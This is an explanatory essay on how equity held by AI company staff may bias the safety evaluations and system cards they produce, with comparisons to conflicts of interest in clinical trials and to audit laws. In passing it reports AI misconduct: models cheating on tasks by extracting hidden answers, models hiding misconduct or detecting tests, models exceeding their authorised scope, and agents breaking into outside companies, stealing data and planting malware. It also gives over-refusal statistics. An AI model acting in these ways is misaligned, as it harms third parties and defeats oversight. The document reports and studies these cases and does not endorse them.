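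Prospective participants seem to care about equity in particular. In a 2008 experiment, Kevin Weinfurt and colleagues asked more than 3,000 American adults with asthma or diabetes to consider joining an invented drug trial. People who read that the investigator owned stock in the drug company were less willing to join than those who read that the company paid for each patient enrolled. The differences were modest, and people may answer differently when a real doctor asks them to join. But their reaction makes sense, because only the stock gives the investigator a stake in the result.

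## How AI company staff with equity evaluate their own models

The FDA's disclosure rule does not cover shares that a company's own employees hold. At AI companies, employees run many of the tests that inform the decision to release a model. These tests, called model evaluations, measure what a model can do or tends to do, including whether it is dangerous. The company publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, pay their staff partly in equity.

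### What the shares are worth

Anthropic's employees hold stock options and restricted stock units, which turn into shares as they vest. Employees earn this equity in stages, typically over four years, and lose whatever has not vested if they leave.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting the shares that staff could still receive, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) cites regulatory filings showing that the company had issued 1.77 billion options, at an average purchase price of $2.91 a share, and more than a billion stock units. Mint values these holdings at about $232 billion at the IPO price, or nearly $44 million for each of some 5,300 employees. The true average is probably a little lower, because employees would have to pay about $5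 billion to exercise the options, and former staff may own some of them.

Most employees hold less equity than the average. Mint's follow-up, also headed *Anthropic IPO windfall*, reports estimates from Hill.com, a marketplace for private shares. About 5,100 employees (96%) held equity worth more than $1 million, around 2,800 had more than $10 million and nearly 600 had more than $100 million. Each of the seven co-founders held shares worth $19 billion to $20 billion at the listing price.

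None of these accounts describes a separate pay arrangement for evaluation staff. If Hill.com is right, only about 200 people at the company held $1 million or less, so most of the evaluators were probably millionaires on paper.

Suppose an employee with $10 million in shares finds a dangerous flaw, the company delays a model, and the shares fall by 2%. She loses $200,000, and a colleague with $44 million loses $880,000. Holding options instead of shares hardly changes these losses, because an option to buy at $2.91 is worth almost as much as a share. But the price rose 17% on the first day of trading, so ordinary market movements can easily outweigh the effect of any one test.

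### When staff can sell

Before the listing, Anthropic's staff could sell shares only when the company arranged a sale. In 2025 it offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of people who had worked there for at least two years, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. OpenAI has arranged larger sales. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) lists three, the last of which was a buyback that OpenAI funded itself.

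| Opportunity for staff to sell | Total sold by staff | Company valuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, November 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | $61.5 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion |

Anthropic's valuation reached $965 billion in its last private funding round, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. It rose to about $1.5 trillion when the company listed. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June 2026. In September, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

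Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares before a model had been proven. They could sell 10% on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, early in 2027. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the prospectus allowed employees, other non-founder insiders and certain other shareholders to sell up to 316 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the listing price.

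After those two opportunities, most employees will have to schedule their sales in advance under a US 10b5-1 plan. They set the number of shares, the price and the date, and many must then wait at least 60 days to sell. An evaluator who discovers a serious flaw on Monday therefore can't sell on Tuesday. But if she has a sale scheduled for next month, she has a reason to hope the bad news comes out after it.

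Anthropic also encourages its staff to give shares to charity. Those who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three times as much. Later hires can pledge a quarter, which the company matches equally. A pledge reduces what an employee can personally gain, but someone who cares about the charity still wants the shares to do well.

Other AI developers also pay staff in equity. SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, listed in June 2026, which reportedly made about 4,400 of its 22,000 employees millionaires. Google and Meta also give their staff stock, but both have large advertising businesses, so one model evaluation should affect their share prices less.

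### How Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, two months before the listing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model covers weapons, hacking, the automation of AI research, and misalignment (a tendency to act against what its developers and users want).

Anthropic chose the main tests. It wrote its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the dangers to look for and the thresholds that matter. Its staff then ran the tests and judged whether the model had crossed each threshold.

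Some of those judgments left a lot of room for discretion. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones. It reasoned that the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos below the higher threshold. But Anthropic had acknowledged some uncertainty about the Mythos verdict three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for that model, and if it was wrong about Mythos, it was probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too.

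For AI research, one question was whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's own development and kept it there. The company said its internal measures showed no such acceleration. Answering the question requires estimating how fast the work would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, complained that Anthropic was going "on vibes" with the previous Opus model because the tests of a model's ability to work on its own were "fully saturated". Models already score so highly on a saturated test that it can't distinguish a dangerous model from a slightly weaker one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported a similar difficulty in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were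 also getting harder to measure. As the tests become less informative, evaluators have to rely more on their own judgment, which gives a financial interest more room to influence them.

Anthropic also decided whether to release the model. Under its October 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, made the final decision and informed the board. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the procedure for Opus 5.5 may have differed. If co-founders still approved releases, the people making the final decision had far more money at stake than anyone running the tests.

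### What the outside testers saw

Anthropic named METR and the company Frontier Design among its outside testers. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 over 10 business days, through the interface that software developers use, and tested it on five tasks. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anthropic did not pay METR. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

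METR looked at whether AI had dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic, or would now do so. It did not check whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy, and it did not assess alignment in its summary. Anthropic wrote in the card that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. That testing gave useful support on this one question, but readers had to take most of Anthropic's other conclusions on trust.

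Anthropic also advertised its alignment results to customers. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reported that the model had the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which tests Claude in thousands of simulated scenarios. The evaluators' safety result therefore also helped to sell the product.

In the announcement, Anthropic told customers that Opus 5.5 was more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. In the card, it described the results as similar or better. The difference is small, but it resembles the gap in the drug studies whose conclusions were more favourable than their results.

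The card also contains unwelcome results, which suggests that staff were not hiding all of them. In tests of the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards that customers get, Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model compared. It did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single harmful requests, mainly about illegal drugs, and regressed in longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic had also raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" earlier in 2026, following incidents.

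### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies switched off some of their safety filters so that the tests could run.

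The main tool was an auditing agent built on Claude. It simulated users in invented situations, starting from 250 prompts, and another copy of Claude scored the conversations. Most of the reported scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. The scoring model was not shown which company's model it was judging, except in rare cases where the tested model identified itself.

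Anthropic's staff found that, overall, o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as or better than their own models. Every model except o3 was sometimes sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse on misuse, often giving detailed help with simulated requests about drugs, bombs and attacks on sporting events. The model most likely to refuse reasonable requests was o3, which clearly did so in only about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

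The praise for o3 is good evidence that equity did not decide every result, because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest. But the comparison was inexact. The team ran Claude without extended thinking, so it did not reason at length before answering, whereas o3 always reasons first. They left out OpenAI's o3-pro because their tools didn't work well with it. They also knew their own models much better. They warned that the absolute scores meant little because the choice of 250 prompts was fairly arbitrary.

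OpenAI published its half on the same day. It found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier to trick into breaking their rules than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual errors, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's staff, too, reported strengths in a rival's models. Each company also had a reason to be polite, since the other was about to publish findings about its models, and the two exchanged results before publishing.

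The exercise could not measure whether evaluators favour their own company, because the two companies used different tests. Measuring this would require both teams to score the same conversations from both companies' models. In a hypothetical example where lower scores are better, Anthropic's team gives Claude a 3 and o3 a 5, while OpenAI's team gives Claude a 5 and o3 a 3. Each team favours its own model by two points, whichever model is better. If both teams preferred the same model by the same margin, there would be no sign of favouritism.

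### How the test set-up changes the score

One team can get very different scores from a single set of tests, so when a developer and an outsider report different scores for the same model, the developer's financial interest may not be the cause.

METR's usual measure is the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

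| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and tests were the same. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

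A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how evaluators score cheating. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves six without cheating, cheats on eight and fails six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator excludes those eight attempts. If a developer used one rule and an outsider another, their results could differ by up to 40 percentage points even if neither was biased.

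Results can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what it can see and do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score may be closer to what a customer using OpenAI's tools would get. Both scores are legitimate, but OpenAI told the public that its model "saturates" the test, which fits only the higher one. A financial interest could influence which score a company publicises.

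An outsider's agreement with the developer may not be fully independent either. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Because its own measurement was very uncertain, METR relied partly on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

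METR took some comfort from the bad behaviour that it and OpenAI had found. OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model closely enough to catch incidents, including attempts to hide misconduct, and had told METR about them. METR said it might worry more if future models seemed better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The same doubt applies to the record audit scores for Claude Opus 5.5. Evaluators who own shares have a reason to accept such scores at face value, and METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to check them.

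### A shelved model, shorter tests and a weaker pledge

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. The company's own staff had produced a result that stopped a product launch while the company was reportedly trying to raise money at a much higher valuation.

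This is the best evidence that staff with equity can deliver bad news and that managers with equity can act on it. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution. It had already acknowledged that in July its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, so another incident might have reduced the value of its shares more than a delay would. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do about a subtler problem that outsiders were unlikely to notice.

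The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they'd had six months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation could account for some of the reduction, but a tester with less time has fewer chances to find unexpected problems.

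In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September it called on the industry to pace the development of the most advanced models.

Managers, not evaluators, made these decisions about schedules and policy. The decisions show that a company can weaken its safety testing even if every evaluator is impartial, but not that any evaluator misjudged a result because of her shares. Pressure from shareholders, including the managers themselves, could explain the decisions, but so could a sincere belief that a cautious company helps nobody by falling behind.

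### Staff who gave up equity

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress for OpenAI's governance team, resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and he refused even though he risked losing his vested shares. The *New York Times* reported that the shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so.

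Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. He left about ten weeks before the listing and, according to NDTV, before his equity had vested.

Both men put their views ahead of a large sum of money, so holding equity doesn't stop everyone from acting on their views. But people who make that choice usually leave, and their departure can change the overall judgment of the group that remains. Suppose five of a company's 20 evaluators think a model is too dangerous to release. If three of the five resign, the share who object falls from 25% to about 12%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

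Equity can also keep doubters in their jobs. Andrew Benson, whom CNN interviewed about the listing, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that they understood what they would give up by leaving, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. A worried evaluator who stays for the money might still argue for delay in internal meetings. The OpenAI agreement posed a different danger because it could have stopped people from speaking even after they had left.

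### No study of evaluators' equity

No published study appears to link AI evaluators' equity to their findings. Such a study would be hard to do inside a company like Anthropic, where almost everyone holds shares, because there would be hardly any evaluators without equity for comparison. System cards also don't show who made each judgment or how much equity that person held.

A company could test whether equity biases its staff by removing the model's name from a set of test transcripts and asking employees with large and small holdings, as well as outside evaluators, to rate how dangerous the behaviour was. If employees with more equity gave lower ratings only when they could tell that the model was their company's, that would be evidence of bias. The study would need to compare people with similar jobs and experience, because the employees with the most equity are mainly those who joined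 early, and they may also know the models best.

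## How far the comparison with clinical investigators applies to AI evaluators

Nobody has measured how equity affects the judgment of AI evaluators, so the closest evidence comes from medicine. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a state bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likened the most capable AI models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs and called for regulation that could block unsafe models. He was comparing the products, but the people who test them work under different conditions.

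| | University investigator testing a drug | AI company employee testing a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employer | A university or hospital | The company that makes the model |
| Equity in the company | Usually none | Almost always, often worth millions |
| Who writes the test plan | The sponsor or investigator, with review by an ethics committee | The company |
| Public registration of the plan | Expected before the first participant joins | No general requirement |
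| Control group | Usual in late trials | Other models, often the company's own earlier ones |
| Blinding | Common | Possible when scoring results, but not standard |
| Who approves the product | The FDA | The company |
| Outsiders' access to the evidence | The FDA can audit the data | By agreement with the company |
| Who bears the harm | Participants who consented, and later patients | Users, and outsiders who never agreed to the risk |

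### Test plans, controls and repeat tests

The lack of a control group is a problem for only some AI evaluations. A drug trial needs one because patients often get better or worse without the drug. An evaluator testing whether a model can break into a computer needs no comparison if the model succeeds. To measure how much a model helps people, though, she has to compare, for instance, how far amateurs get with a dangerous experiment when they can ask the model and when they have only a search engine.

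The lack of registration matters more. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how it scored cheating. METR had a standard rule and published every figure, but an evaluator who had not fixed a rule in advance could report only the figure she preferred. Anthropic's scaling policy sets some danger thresholds before the tests, which partly serves the purpose of a trial registry, but staff still have to decide how to measure vague ones, such as whether AI has doubled the pace of research.

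AI evaluation has a big advantage over drug trials because a second team can repeat many tests of a model within days, and so could catch a biased result before it does much harm. The larger retest of Tseng's ointment came out three years after his paper. But a model, unlike a drug, can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so two teams may get the same falsely reassuring result.

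The second team also needs the company's permission. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A drug company that wants to sell its product in the United States can't refuse to show the FDA its data.

An AI test can harm people who had no part in it. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) describe how Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. Anthropic found out months later, when it reviewed its records. A patient can ask about an investigator's shares before joining a trial, but these companies could not ask about the testers'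 interests because they did not know a test was under way.

### Closer to a drug company's own staff

Tseng and Wilson held shares in companies that did not employ them, and their universities or hospitals could in principle have stopped them. An AI company's evaluators are more like scientists on a drug company's payroll. They may own stock, their managers usually own much more of it, and the company can dismiss them.

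The medical evidence on such employees is mixed. Company employees accounted for most of the association in Rattinger and Bero's diabetes trials, but Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found no clear link with employment after adjustment. Their odds ratio for stock ownership combines academics with company staff, so it can't be used to predict how much equity would sway an AI company's evaluators.

Drug companies rely on employees with shares to run many of their trials, and some of those trials fail publicly, as Corcept's did. One reason is that drug companies do not decide whether their own results are good enough for approval. Freedman and Hadfield contrast this with AI companies, which decide for themselves what counts as passing. Freedman has an interest in the argument because he runs Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, but the contrast is accurate. AI companies have employees with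 the same conflict of interest and no regulator to judge their results. Theranos is a warning about this combination, since it also avoided FDA review for most of its tests.

### Scores that help sales and delay them

An investigator who owns shares in a drug company wants the drug to look effective and safe. An evaluator at an AI company can have reasons to want the same score to be high and reasons to want it to be low. A model that does well on hacking tests is easier to sell because it can find weaknesses in a customer's software, but the company may have to add safeguards before releasing it.

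Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company must delay any model that solves at least 70% of a set of hacking tasks. A score of 68% would suit shareholders best, since it is high enough to advertise but low enough to allow an immediate release. If the scores of many models clustered just below such thresholds, that would be evidence of bias. This check would work only for numerical thresholds, and companies often rely on an overall judgment instead.

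An evaluator can also get a low danger score by not trying very hard. A model may fail a task at first and succeed once someone gives it better instructions or tools. The Infuse trials had a similar weakness, because their poor methods for detecting harm left some complications unrecorded. Testers in both fields can therefore understate harm without falsifying anything. The studies that compare published trials are little help here, because they mostly count whether the main result favoured the product, and on a hacking test it isn't obvious which result favours the product.

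### Paying evaluators in cash

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who work on AI risk, observed that nearly all AI company staff receive much of their pay in equity, including those who decide whether a model is safe to release. The people whose job is to raise the alarm could therefore lose huge sums by doing so. The post proposed paying them in cash instead, but no leading AI company appears to have adopted the idea.

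The first objection in the replies was cost. One reader estimated that the large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for 1,000 people would cost roughly $600 million a year. But the proposal covers only evaluators, and on the same figures, replacing equity for 50 of them would cost about $28 million a year. *Startup Equity*, a blog post about pay at young companies, suggests that a company could raise the cash by selling the shares it would have given them.

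Recruitment is a harder problem. Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold between its 2025 buyback and its listing. An employee who received $500,000 in shares at the earlier valuation could have held about $12 million by November 2026, before allowing for dilution from new shares. A colleague who took cash would still have had $500,000 unless she invested it. Nobody could have counted on such a rise, and the price could now fall. Even so, a skilled researcher who hopes for a similar rise may prefer a job building models to a job testing them.

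The company must also decide who counts as an evaluator. Respondents named its leaders, safety staff and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its flaws). If only the testers gave up equity, Anthropic's co-founders would keep their multibillion-dollar stakes while having a large say over releases. The company would also have to make any researcher who moved into evaluation sell the shares from her old job. One respondent warned that a strict boundary would discourage people from moving into or out of the role.

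Another respondent supported cash pay but also made a case for equity. An evaluator who owns shares and still calls for a delay shows that she means it, because she will lose money too. Her colleagues may accept the decision more readily from someone in their own position than from separate safety staff. A critic replied that a company should act on the size of the risk, whatever the evaluator sacrificed to report it. The respondent agreed but did not expect companies to manage risk that well.

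The respondent is probably right about how companies behave. But an evaluator's sacrifice can persuade colleagues only after she has recognised the danger, and her shares may affect whether she recognises it.

Readers also suggested other ways to pay evaluators. One was equity that pays out only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial, though somebody would have to judge when that had happened. Another was to pay evaluators nothing until they were proved right, then award them a huge prize. A reply pointed out that this could exclude good evaluators who have no other income. If only correct warnings earned the prize, evaluators would also have a reason to exaggerate dangers.

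Some clinical trials have banned investigators from holding shares in the companies whose products they test, but these bans have mostly applied to outside investigators. GUSTO had such a ban and was still a very large trial, while the Fracture Intervention Trial exempted Merck's own employees from its ban. So there is good evidence that a ban is workable for outsiders, but very little about how it would affect a company's staff.

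### Interests that remain without shares

Joe Carlsmith discussed his own conflict of interest in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, shortly before he joined Anthropic in November 2025. He had led research on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and his new job was to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He acknowledged that holding equity might make him less inclined to push for things that could harm Anthropic commercially. He could also come to depend on his salary, or absorb the views of the people around him.

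Carlsmith already owned other stocks that tend to rise and fall with the AI industry, so he would have had a financial interest in the industry even if he had refused Anthropic's shares. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see the shares lose value, but he accepted that his incentives might still be distorted. When a critic asked why he felt comfortable taking the equity, he replied that he would accept it for now and might give it up later. He gave weight to how much he could donate, his own security and freedom, and helping his family.

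Being able to afford a loss only weakens the incentive, since a person with ample savings would still rather have another $5 million. Under his plan, he also decides for himself when the conflict has become too serious. But he described the plan publicly under his own name, whereas readers of a system card don't learn what its evaluators own.

Giving up shares may achieve little for someone with other strong ties to the company. Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) why she had not sold or donated all her equity. It carried important voting rights, and he thought he could not claim to be impartial while married to her, even if she owned no shares.

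Equity pledged to charity can still bias its holder. One Anthropic employee, who had made a legally binding pledge to give away half of their equity, conceded that the pledged half was still a source of bias because they wanted the money to reach causes they cared about. The employee reasoned that giving up their own shares would barely change their interest in the company's success, because colleagues with similar aims held far more equity.

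Suppose an employee has pledged $5 million in shares and her colleagues have pledged $1 billion in shares to the same causes. If the share price falls by 5%, the causes lose $250,000 from her pledge and $50 million from her colleagues' pledges. If she had no equity, the causes would still lose more than 99% as much, so she would have almost as much charitable reason to hope that the price holds up. An outside evaluator could have the same reason if she supports those causes, or if her organisation hopes to receive some of the money. Her position would resemble that of university ethics committee members who own no shares but whose employer does.

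A pledge can increase the total at stake. Suppose an early Anthropic employee has $10 million in shares and pledges half, and the company adds three times the pledged amount, also in shares. A 5% fall in the share price now costs her $250,000 instead of $500,000, but it costs the charity $1 million.

The employee who had pledged half thought equity had a tiny effect compared with friends, colleagues and a secure, high-status job. They could hardly remember thinking about their shares when they argued for measures that would cost Anthropic money. Another reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee may be right about social pressure, which cash pay would not reduce. That is a reason to add evaluators from outside the company, but it doesn't show that the shares are harmless.

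### Whether the fear of disaster makes shareholders careful

One respondent to *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* worried that people paid entirely up front no longer have a stake in the future they are supposed to protect. On this view, shares might work better because a disaster would destroy their value.

Whether an evaluator's shares give her a financial reason to prefer release depends on how much she would lose from a delay compared with her expected loss from a disaster. Suppose she owns $5 million of stock, and delaying a model would cut the share price by 5%, costing her $250,000. If releasing it now carries a 1% chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless, her expected loss from release is $50,000. Delay would remove that risk, but she would still expect to be $200,000 better off if the model were released now.

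In general, delay is better for her shares only if $p \times L > d$. Here $p$ is how much the delay reduces the probability of disaster, $L$ is the fraction of the shares' value that a disaster would destroy, and $d$ is the fraction lost through delay. With $L = 1$ and $d = 5\%$, the delay must reduce the probability by more than five percentage points. Other assumptions can reverse the result, and some reverse it back:

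| Assumptions (all invented) | Cost of delay | Expected loss avoided | Better for her shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% cost of delay, 1% chance of total loss | $250,000 | $50,000 | Release |
| The chance of total loss is 10% | $250,000 | $500,000 | Delay |
| Delay costs only 0.5% | $25,000 | $50,000 | Delay |
| The price recovers from the delay before she sells | $0 | $50,000 | Delay |
| The chance is 10%, but delay removes only a quarter of it | $250,000 | $125,000 | Release |
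| The chance is 10%, but she will have sold 60% of her shares before any disaster | $250,000 | $200,000 | Release |

The last row matters more now that Anthropic's staff can sell their shares more easily. An evaluator who plans to sell soon bears most of the cost of a delay today but little of the cost of a disaster in three years. Staff had fewer chances to sell before the listing, so they had more reason to think about the long term.

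A serious incident would also probably not wipe out the shares' value. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation well above the one at which its staff had sold shares in August. Investors may have judged that the attack showed how capable the models were, or that it would cost OpenAI little.

Above all, shareholders can lose only what they own, while a disaster can cost other people far more. Suppose delaying a release would reduce the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 5%, or $75 billion, but would avoid a 1% chance of a disaster that wipes out the company and does $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. Delay is clearly worse for the shareholders, who would lose $75 billion to avoid an expected loss of $15 billion. But it is clearly better for society, because it also avoids $100 billion of expected harm to outsiders, for a total of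 $115 billion.

Equity adds even less protection against the largest disasters. If AI killed everyone, no shareholder would survive to bear the financial loss, and an evaluator who wants to live already has a better reason to prevent such a disaster.

Experience elsewhere gives little support to the argument that equity makes people cautious. Wilson had good reason to fear that a death would ruin Genovo, yet the Penn trial continued after several serious liver reactions. Broughman and Wansley (2023) observe in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that venture capitalists have given founders more equity while start-ups have taken unprecedented risks. The founders also gained more control, so equity may not have made them bolder, but it evidently did not make them cautious.

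### Independence rules for outside evaluators

Proposals and laws on conflicts of interest in AI evaluation mostly cover outside evaluators. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) proposed that governments require developers to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. Evaluators would have to certify their independence, which might include disclosing any equity they own. The developer's own staff would still test its models, even if they owned equity in the company.

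Anthropic's framework also covers testers who depend on a company without owning any of it. It warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most generous assessor. Possible remedies include paying evaluators from a common fund and randomly assigning highly rated evaluators to companies. The Infuse case supports this approach, because the reanalyses Yale commissioned were much more credible than the earlier assurances from researchers Medtronic had paid.

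California has gone furthest in writing such rules into law. AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, creates a state register of AI auditors. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids auditors from examining a company if they have a financial or other interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence. Reasonable audit fees don't count as such an interest. If auditors break the rules, the state can remove them from the register and refer them to the Attorney General.

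The enacted wording is less strict than an earlier draft, which, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, barred auditors with any financial interest in the company beyond their payment. Under the enacted wording, a large shareholding should rule an auditor out, but a small one might not. The rule applies to the registered auditor, which may be a firm, so if an employee owns shares, someone has to decide whether those shares compromise the whole firm.

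The law covers jobs as well as shares. For 12 months after leaving a company, a former employee can't audit work she had material responsibility for there. An auditor can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The original bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the legislature dropped that provision. An auditor could therefore start negotiating for a job with stock options the month after finishing a favourable report on the company.

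AB 1405 would not apply to the evaluators who wrote Claude's system cards, because it covers only people who assess AI on behalf of a third party. It also covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. In July 2026 the Assembly committee noted that California did not yet require any independent AI audits. As of December 2026, auditors don't have to register until January 2029.

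SB 813, which became law on the same day, concerns independent verification organisations that will assess the risks of AI systems. A state agency has until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating them, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An earlier draft of the bill would have made conflicts of interest a ground for suspending auditors. How strictly California limits these organisations' shareholdings may depend on the agency's decisions. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would license similar organisations nationally, as Freedman and Hadfield explain.

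Anthropic has also supported Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's voluntary code of practice, which it groups with laws that require developers to be open about their safety policies. Openness makes it easier for others to find an evaluator's mistakes, but it doesn't by itself stop the evaluator from owning shares, just as an investigator who discloses her shares to the FDA can keep them.

The newest commitments to outside evaluation depend on the AI companies' goodwill. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a White House accord that provides for external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so nobody could use it to enforce a ban on auditors holding shares in the companies they audit.

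Embedded evaluators could get the deep access that METR thinks outsiders will need. But they would work beside the company's staff every day and might adopt their views or hope for a job there. A ban on owning shares would need to come with limits on later employment and a right to publish without the company's approval.

Anthropic's listing has created a further problem, because any outside evaluator can now buy its shares. An evaluator might also learn of a dangerous flaw before other investors do and be tempted to trade on it, as some trial investigators have done. A ban on direct holdings would be easy to obey, because listed shares are easy to sell. It could exempt broad investment funds, as the Fracture Intervention Trial did. If Anthropic made up 2% of a fund, an evaluator with $100,000 in it would have only $2,000 invested in the company.
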